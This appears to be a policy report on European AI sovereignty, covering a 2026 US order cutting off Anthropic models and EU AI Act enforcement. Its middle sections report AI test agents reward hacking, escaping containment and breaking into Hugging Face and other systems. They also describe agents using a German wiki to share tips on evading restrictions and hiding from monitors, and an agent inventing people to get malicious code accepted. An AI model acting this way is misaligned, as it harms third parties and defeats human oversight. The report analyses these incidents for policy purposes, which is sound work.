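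After the formal controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on when Mythos 5 could go to Glasswing's foreign partners. The government therefore kept some influence over who in Europe got the model.

### European reactions

The Commission's first response was cautious. Its spokesman, Regnier, said on 14 June that the risks were shared and that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Regnier did not dispute that the new models raised serious security concerns. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the next day that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She also called for faster adoption of measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology,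 according to China Daily's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026).

The Commission had proposed its package of such measures on 3 June, so the order could support the case for the package but did not prompt it. The debate about frontier AI was also already under way. The scenario *Europe 2031* had come out on 11 June, and the European Parliament was due to discuss technological sovereignty the following week at the request of the liberal Renew Europe group. In a press release for the group, *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models*, Aziz-Rohlje (2026) condemned the order and called for faster investment in research and computing.

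In *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), the industry group European AI Forum called the order a reckoning for years of hesitation and demanded an immediate summit on AI sovereignty. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, outside experts agreed that Europe had a problem, but some wanted it to invest in its own AI while others preferred to secure American models through contracts and trade policy.

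### The search for guaranteed access

French President Emmanuel Macron tried diplomacy first. On 17 June, at the G7 summit in Evian, he led talks with other leaders and technology executives, including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. They discussed releasing the most advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Macron wanted those partners to include Europeans.

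Other American partners also liked the idea. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, said he wanted partners to help set common standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". Nine days after the Evian talks, Lutnick used the same phrase in his letter partly restoring Mythos 5, which admitted "certain trusted partners", meaning the American organisations on his list (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

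The EU had another opportunity to bargain at the time. The US State Department leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other things AI needs without relying on China. France was sceptical and described the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that early in June the member states were preparing to let the Commission join after it had assured them about how the initiative would work. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) is dated 25 June, when Europeans still could not use Fable 5.

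In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's “Kill Switch” Fears*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, Nick Reiners (2026) reports that France dropped its objections after informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American export controls, for example on ASML's machines. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, had travelled to Washington to sign the declaration. His main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and AI models, but he returned without one.

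Reiners wrote that, as of 13 October, the EU had no such guarantee, even an informal one. It is unclear whether Washington has offered one since. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two weeks after the G7 summit, so Reiners's claim that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the summit is too simple. But OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request, so informal control was growing.

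The American AI Exports Program might offer another route. It can give financing and preferential export licences to groups of American companies that sell AI technology abroad. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) cautioned in August that the programme's final form was still unknown. A preferential licence would also help the seller without guaranteeing the buyer continued service.

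### One order and four ways of running a model

The effect of an order like the one in June on a European organisation depends on how it gets its AI. An imaginary hospital in Lyon, for example, uses a model to summarise patients' records and help its programmers maintain the booking system.

With **hosted access**, the hospital sends each request to Fable 5 over the internet, and the requests start to fail late on Friday night. The staff may not have known that they depended on Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that some business software moves to the newest model automatically. The hospital can switch to Opus 4.8 the same night, but should first check that the summaries are still accurate and that its data rules allow the change. Using a somewhat weaker model for two and a half weeks would be a nuisance but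 probably not a medical emergency, though an order covering every American model would be far worse.

If the hospital instead uses an **American model on European servers** and an American company operates the service, the hospital is in the same position, because the order binds the supplier wherever its machines are. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) accepts that hosting on French soil may help France in negotiations but says it would not prevent a cut-off. A European company with a licensed copy of the weights could physically keep running the model, but it would be defying an American order, and export law applies most clearly to weights. A company that also does business in the United States would probably comply.

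If the hospital runs **downloaded open weights** on its own computers, its service continues. American export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions. If the model is Chinese, the Commerce Department also has no developer to send a letter to. But the hospital has to pay for the hardware and staff, and install safety fixes itself.

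A **European model on American chips** also keeps working if it runs on European-owned computers. The June order named two Anthropic models, and processors already in a French data centre do not need an ongoing licence from Washington. The danger comes when the developer wants to buy more chips. The Biden administration adopted country-by-country limits on chip exports, which the Trump administration repealed in May 2025. A future government could bring them back, which would slow work on the developer's next model but leave the current one running.

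Either of the last two arrangements would have protected the hospital in June. Open-weight models are available now, so the June order by itself is a stronger argument for keeping a fallback than for building a European frontier model. The case for a European model depends on how much better it would be than the open-weight models, and how long Europe could keep getting the chips to improve it.

### A kill switch or a hasty safety measure

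The French AI and Digital Council considers the order the "kill switch" that Europeans had feared and groups it with other American cut-offs. In 2019, Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an order by President Trump. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. The council still thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services, such as office software and cloud hosting, is unlikely.

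Reiners thinks the European fears are overblown. He believes the administration reacted hastily to an alleged jailbreak and used export controls because it had no other tool. He argues that if it wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so with less harm to the United States than by ordering some of the country's most profitable companies to stop serving customers.

His explanation fits the events of 12 June better. The order took the models away from Americans too, and there is no sign that Washington asked Europe for anything in exchange for lifting it. His explanation also accounts for the order's ban on foreigners, which makes little sense as a safety measure because a jailbreak works just as well for a criminal in the US as for one abroad. Export law is about foreigners, so an administration that used it would end up restricting them whatever the danger was.

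The partial lifting on 26 June is harder for Reiners to explain. Officials had had two weeks to think by then, yet they restored Mythos 5 to American organisations while allied governments and companies waited. Reiners himself thinks Washington wants allies to be loyal to American technology while keeping the right to use its own dominance when convenient. The phrase "kill switch" also describes a power as well as an intention. Rozenshtein uses it for the order's practical effect, without claiming that anybody was trying to coerce Europe.

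The motive still matters because it determines which remedy would work. Advance notice, exemptions for essential services and an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is could help protect Europeans from hasty orders. Anthropic is drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The June jailbreak would probably have scored low on the first two measures. These remedies would not restrain a government that meant to coerce Europe. In that case, only a model that Washington cannot switch off would help. Haste looks like the more frequent danger, since people will keep finding jailbreaks in new models.

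### Safety in Washington, supply failure in Europe

A shutdown can be a sound safety measure for the government that orders it and still be a supply failure for people abroad who depend on the model. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks described, and anyone could have used Fable 5 to attack hospitals, stopping the model within 90 minutes would have been right. Consulting 27 European governments first would have given attackers more time. But the hospital in Lyon would still have lost its service.

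Building the model in Europe would not remove this conflict. If the French government ordered a French developer to withdraw a dangerous model, a Polish hospital that used it would lose access. The hospital might be treated better because both countries belong to the EU, but the danger could still justify the interruption. With open weights, the hospital could keep using the model, but a serious jailbreak would also remain usable for as long as anyone kept a copy.

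A government that can stop dangerous models therefore cannot promise that no model will ever be stopped. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that government should be able to block models with unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Europeans can reasonably seek that protection too, by asking to see the evidence, to keep an older model while the new one is blocked, and to get the new one back on the same terms as Americans. On 12 June, Europeans kept the older models, and Americans lost Fable 5 as well. Regnier's complaint about discrimination applies best to 26 June, when more than 100 American organisations got Mythos 5 back and ENISA still had no access.

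## The OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face and the German case for European AI

The next big incident after the June order involved model risk rather than a supply failure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a French-founded platform where developers publish and download open-weight models. An agent is a model that carries out a many-step task by itself, using software tools. Nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the break-in showed that Europe needed both stronger safeguards and AI of its own. The break-in is good evidence for stronger safeguards. It also shows that defenders need models they can run themselves, but those models do not have to be European.

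### The break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, so it had switched off some of their safeguards. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents should have worked separately and without internet access. Instead they found ways to leave each other messages and get online, and some began looking for the answers on other companies' computers.

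The intrusion into Hugging Face began on Saturday 11 July and grew over the weekend. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 secrets such as passwords and keys.

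Hugging Face noticed the attack itself, stopped it and told law enforcement. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented.

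Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI mainly blames reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a good score. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly inferred that the scoring would reject it and kept attacking Hugging Face for no gain. In its written reasoning, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", then weighed the risk against the goal. Axios reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded such methods, which may have reinforced them.

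OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. After an outage in early July, engineers rebuilt the affected system and restarted the evaluations, because the people in charge did not realise that the agents were communicating. Better isolation and better communication among OpenAI's staff would have helped.

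### A German wiki becomes a message board

The case with a German victim became public only in September. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a publicly editable German-language site for programmers. Researchers including the head of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale found more than 15,000 edits by agents, starting in May. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

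The agents used the pages to exchange tips on cheating in tests, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding from human monitors. Business Today (2026) reports that the wiki's moderator noticed the first spam on 2 June and spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting it, tens of hours in all. The agents responded by creating backup pages. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI.

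Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the Reuters report and said that such incidents required more transparency (Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026)). It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Days later, researchers named at least 12 more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had acted without permission (Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026)).

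The wiki takeover did much less damage than the break-in at Hugging Face, but it is more worrying in one respect. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had asked models to hack and had removed some of the safeguards against hacking. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the wiki takeover suggests such behaviour may also occur outside cybersecurity tests.

### Similar failures at Anthropic, Meta and Google

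After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, the day Wildberger spoke to Reuters. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor, Irregular.

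Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 got its malicious package onto PyPI. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used what it gained to enter a security company's infrastructure. A third model, built by Anthropic only for research, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

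Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, but later withdrew much of that defence. In a longer assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth break-in, from January, and found that its models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. When Anthropic simulated the PyPI situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

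Meta disclosed a similar break-in on 5 August. The model was Muse Spark 1.1, according to US Senator Blunt Rochester's letter to Meta (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026)). Irregular called the problem the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*. Google had learned of three cases of its own by July but disclosed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked (Willison, 2026). Google said its model had stopped each time it realised the company was real.

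### What Wildberger concluded

Asharq Al-Awsat's *German Minister Urges Faster AI Self-Sufficiency After OpenAI Test Breach* (2026) carries the Reuters interview of 30 July. Wildberger called it "very alarming" that an agent had become autonomous and entered other systems, and asked how far people can control such agents. He concluded that AI needs better safeguards and that Europe should invest more in data centres and develop AI systems that can compete at the frontier. "We need to move faster to achieve self-sufficiency in AI," he said.

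He gave three reasons for self-sufficiency: Europeans see too little of what foreign models can do, a supplier could restrict access at short notice, and Europe has to keep up with global competition. The break-in is relevant mainly to the first. The June order had shown that the risk to access was real, but OpenAI's agents did not restrict anyone's access. Competition would be a reason to build European AI even if every American model behaved perfectly.

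Wildberger had held most of these views before July, so the incident gave him, like the Commission, a new argument for an existing policy. In October 2025 he wanted Europe to build digital infrastructure and depend less on American providers, without turning away from them completely (Reuters' *EU need for 'digital sovereignty' does not mean protectionism, German minister says* (2025)). Before the incident he had also argued for a European frontier model in the newspaper Handelsblatt, saying "Security is not only military", according to osna.fm's *Wildberger Calls for Self-Sustained European AI Powerhouse Model*.

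Wildberger did not say that a European model would be safer. But the break-in strengthens the case for building a European model only if that model would be safer, easier to inspect or useful for defence.

### The small companies' version

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, concentrated on defence in its response to the break-in, first published as *Europe cannot defend itself with AI models it does not own*. The alliance argues that open-weight models with similar hacking skills are already arriving and will put automated attacks within reach of ordinary criminals, so small firms will need AI to defend themselves. It wants Europe to build its own models in the long run, with a great deal of public money spread across several teams, and public authorities to commit in advance to buying European security products. It complains that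 the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would fund data centres but contains little about who will build the models that run in them.

The text is more moderate than its title. In it, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance asks ENISA and the national cybersecurity teams to tell firms now which models are good enough for defence, "including non-EU ones", and how to isolate them. The alliance therefore thinks Europe can defend itself for now with models it does not own. It later republished the same text as *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, with a subtitle that calls for both guidance now and sovereign AI, which fits the argument better.

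The alliance also suspected that OpenAI was partly advertising its model's abilities. This now looks unlikely, because Hugging Face had detected the attack independently, and OpenAI later delayed the release of its Astra model and received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general.

### Would a European developer contain its agents better?

The failures of 2026 give little reason to think so. The best European comparison is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has some of the world's most experienced testers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of them, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to persuade the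 maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

The models were American, but the institute had designed the test. It had deliberately allowed internet access and had not monitored the agents live. A European developer would have to run similar tests on its own models and could make the same mistakes.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and British cases as one problem, because different controls failed in each. OpenAI needed stronger isolation and a faster reaction to alarms. Anthropic needed to check its contractor's set-up, and the British institute needed limits on what agents could do online. Companies can take these precautions in San Francisco or Paris.

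Supporters of European AI could point out that the British institute responded much better when something went wrong. It stopped every run within an hour of the alarm and published its report a week later. At OpenAI, almost eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the decision to stop the tests. The institute has no product to sell, which may explain part of the difference, and a publicly run European laboratory might share that advantage. A private European company would have investors and competitors, as OpenAI does, and might be in even more of a hurry because it would be trying to catch up. Wildberger himself said it was "five minutes to midnight" and urged Europe to pick up the pace.

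### Inspection depends on legal powers

Wildberger's complaint about visibility is much better supported. The public learned of the wiki because outsiders happened to search for it. OpenAI invited researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study the Hugging Face incident, but it set the terms. According to Nolan, the researchers could examine roughly the week around the break-in and had only a few days on site. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told her that such groups have to stay on good terms with a company because it alone decides what access they get. Anthropic's change of mind about its own models also suggests that a developer's first account can be too favorable.

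But even a developer's home country may not get answers. After the July incident, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to tell them. Casar later wrote to OpenAI listing questions from 10 August that it still had not answered, including how many times its models had reached the internet without authorisation. Meanwhile the Commission, which is a foreign authority but has a law behind it, confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, and the AI Office has demanded details from both OpenAI and Anthropic (Stegmüller, *Hugging-Face-Hack*). The Commission has not said when the report arrived, and the public cannot judge how complete it was.

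The best reply is that a law is easier to enforce on a company whose offices, staff and computers are in Europe. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so testing OpenAI's products would not have revealed what the model was doing. Inspectors who could enter the building and question staff would have had a better chance of finding out, if the law covered unreleased models. A European developer also could not avoid European rules by withdrawing a product from the market.

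So it is reasonable to expect that European authorities would have more visibility into a European model. But they would learn nothing from it about OpenAI's models, which broke into Hugging Face. The main way to address Wildberger's worry about limited visibility into foreign AI is to inspect it. European models would help only if they replaced the American ones.

### A European model would not have protected the victims

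OpenAI's agents filled DseWiki with spam although the site had no contract with OpenAI, and this could have happened whether or not its moderator used AI. The agents could have done the same even if Germany had owned the world's best model in May 2026. The moderator needed someone at OpenAI to notice and turn the agents off, or an authority that could identify who was responsible and make them stop. The two companies that had not noticed Claude in their systems mainly needed better security, because the models had got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

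A defender of Wildberger might say that Europe would have more influence over American safety practices if it had its own frontier developer. The developer's engineers would know how to write realistic containment rules, and Washington might take a fellow producer more seriously in negotiations. This effect is plausible, but it is indirect and would take years. In the meantime, another frontier developer would add risk, because it would be one more organisation whose agents can escape. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron responds partly to the same series of incidents and reaches the opposite conclusion, that Europe should leave the frontier race and concentrate on using AI well.

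### Defenders do need a model they control

The alliance's argument is strongest on defence. While investigating the attack, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. It first tried leading hosted models, but they refused because the log was full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the attackers' data, and the passwords in it, inside the company.

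Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an attack. The advice is sound, and it supports technological sovereignty but not self-sufficiency, since GLM-5.2 is Chinese. The American origin of the hosted models was not the problem, because a French company offering hosted access with similar safeguards would probably have blocked the same requests, with good reason.

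Trusted access is another solution. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller use of its models for security work. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might not have needed the Chinese model. But a small firm that has just discovered a break-in has no time to apply, and even an approved firm would have to send its stolen passwords to another company. The supplier could also end the arrangement, or be ordered to. A local copy of a model is a better fallback, even if the firm normally uses a stronger hosted one.

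The case for European models then depends on how long good foreign ones stay available. Chinese developers may stop publishing their weights. In July, the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), and a ban could make new ones harder to obtain. Some authorities will also refuse to trust a Chinese model with a power station's logs, even on an isolated machine. A European open-weight model would address these concerns.

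Defenders might not need a frontier model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. Hugging Face used open-weight models to stop them and work out what they had done. This is only one case, the defender was an unusually skilled AI company, and the agents had a weekend inside its systems. But it suggests that a good model in the right place can be enough for much defensive work. Having the strongest model probably does matter, however, for finding new flaws before attackers do.

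### What Germany did next

On 19 October the German government announced a partnership with Nvidia to bring more of its chips to Germany, reportedly for several hundred million euros. The researchers quoted by the Science Media Center in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026) considered the partnership sensible but no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software. They thought Europe's best chance of catching up was in specific applications of AI. By early November the Commission was also favouring industrial uses over developing highly capable models of its own, according to *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

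Nvidia is also buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. In *Nvidia kauft Hugging Face*, Januschewsky (2026) sees the sale as the loss of another French AI company to American control. An American company will own the main site from which Europeans download open-weight models, which is one more reason to follow Woodward and Rogoyski's advice to keep copies of the weights.

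## Enforcing the EU AI Act against American developers

A government can control a foreign product without owning its maker by setting conditions for its sale. The EU has long done this with cars and medicines, and its AI Act does it with AI. If this works, Europe can reduce the model risk from American AI without building a frontier model. The Commission's power to enforce the rules for the most capable models began on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in at Hugging Face. By 6 December the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened formal proceedings against either. The Commission has strong powers over models on sale in Europe, but lawyers disagree about its powers over unreleased models, such as the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

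### Four duties for the most capable models

Every developer of a general-purpose model must maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. The Act adds duties for models with systemic risk, which comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* lists the main dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and violations of fundamental rights. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk.

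The EU AI Act's *Article 55* sets out four extra duties:

- **Evaluation.** The developer has to test the model with up-to-date methods, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses.
- **Risk mitigation.** It has to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use.
- **Incident reports.** It has to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible remedies.
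- **Security.** It has to protect the model and the machines it runs on, for example against thieves who want the weights.

The article does not specify how much testing is enough or how many days count as undue delay. A voluntary code of practice fills in such details, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta has not signed. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they meet the same duties, and can expect more questions from the Commission.

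As Mistral's signature suggests, the rules apply to European developers too, because they depend on where a company sells its model rather than where it is based.

### What the AI Office can demand

Until August the AI Office could only ask developers to cooperate. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that build on one another, with fines behind them:

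| Power | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Require technical documents, training-data summaries and reports about a model |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to it |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Fines (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

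The Commission can also hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it requests access to a model or asks the developer to take measures. If the developer offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. EU competition authorities have long settled cases this way.

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for companies that withhold information or access. But according to *Article 101*, the European Commission's online text with this July's amendments, the 3% maximum also applies to companies that fail to provide requested information.

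The access power goes further than anything ENISA obtained from Anthropic by negotiation. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, officials can ask for a model's weights, its source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the officials tested.

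In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. It needs an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This power is a European counterpart to the American order of June, and losing a model would affect a hospital in much the same way under either. The Commission has to cite a breach of published rules, which Lutnick's letter did not do.

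Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It can fine a company up to five years after the conduct. For models already on the market before August 2025, full enforcement begins only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This later date applies to few frontier models, because developers replace their best models every few months.

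### From general questions to questions about the break-ins

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in dealings with the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the request, titled "Simple request for information", was not as simple as it sounded. He describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

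Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported two days later that the Commission had asked developers how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside testers, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen would not name the recipients of the safety questions, saying only that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models and excluded some companies already in close contact with the Commission.

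These were mostly questions that a regulator would ask any developer. Questions about the break-ins followed in the autumn. On 9 October, the German news agency dpa reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control (dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). The same day, the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

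Virkkunen spoke publicly about the requests in Dublin on 14 October. She said the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" but did not name any company (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Euronews identified the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic that morning. Both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

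OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Four months without a fine or a formal case is not unusually slow. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The platforms' duties under that law began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. If the AI investigations open this winter, their timing will be similar.

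### Does the Act cover a model that is not yet for sale?

The Commission may lose such a case over the Act's scope. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Lawmakers wanted to let companies and universities experiment without having to meet all of the Act's requirements. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test and mainly involved a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

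Read literally, the exclusion exempts such a test from the whole Act, including Article 55. Constantin reports that lawyers take this view. In *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, The Next Web similarly interprets the reporting duty as applying only once a model is on the market.

The other side can point out that Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. That word would seem to have little purpose if nothing before release counted. Under Recital 115, one of the Act's explanatory passages, developers should also report serious incidents that result from developing a model. This argument is good but not decisive, because companies keep developing models after they go on sale, and "development" could refer only to that later work.

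*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), whose full title adds "If We're Lucky", takes a position between these two. It concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty. OpenAI did inform the AI Office, but this does not settle what the law required, since a company may report out of caution.

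The Commission's ability to act on an incident during testing could depend on whether one of the models involved happened to be on sale already. If one was, the developer can hardly describe the whole test as pre-release work. Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company during one of Anthropic's tests, is a commercial product, so it matters whether that test took place before or after its release. An incident involving only an unreleased prototype would be harder for the Commission to pursue, even if it did more damage.

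The exclusion also has an exception for testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. That definition describes a planned experiment, so an unplanned escape does not fit it well, even though Hugging Face's production servers were part of the real world.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg about another route. Even if the test is exempt, they said, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then ask whether OpenAI, as a company that sells frontier models in Europe, had properly assessed the risks of building them. This looks like the Commission's best chance, especially if it can connect the failure to a model on sale. For example, OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded the kind of behaviour seen at Hugging Face,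 and the same training may have shaped models that Europeans use.

The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for break-ins that happened before it had the power to impose fines. That power began on 2 August, and all the break-ins they disclosed in July took place earlier, although Article 55 already applied. The autumn's requests came after that date, so if either company gave a misleading answer in October, the Commission might find it easier to punish that answer than the break-in itself.

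If the lawyers who favour the narrow reading are right, the gap is serious, because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before anyone outside the company can. But European developers would have the same exemption, so moving frontier development to Europe would not close the gap. Amending Article 2(8) would close it. The amendment could keep the exemption for ordinary research but require a report whenever a model being tested reaches someone else's computers.

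### OpenAI's late or timely report on the German wiki

The takeover of DseWiki tested the reporting duty in a different way, because the takeover did little measurable damage. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report. "Incident reports are not just a tick-box," Commission spokesman Regnier said, adding that companies have to be precise about the remedies they plan.

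He would not say when the report had arrived. OpenAI officials knew about the wiki weeks before the public did, but they could have told the Commission promptly without telling the public. Only the Commission and OpenAI can check whether the report was late, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reporting duty worked.

Even with the date, it would be hard to say which deadline applied. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed in full, allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents stole nothing from the wiki, and their messages to one another, though alarming, fit neither category well. The Next Web rightly calls this a gap. For a regulator, the agents' behaviour is better evidence of future danger than the cost of cleaning up one website. A sensible rule would require a report whenever agents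 act outside their permitted environment or hide from their supervisors, regardless of the damage.

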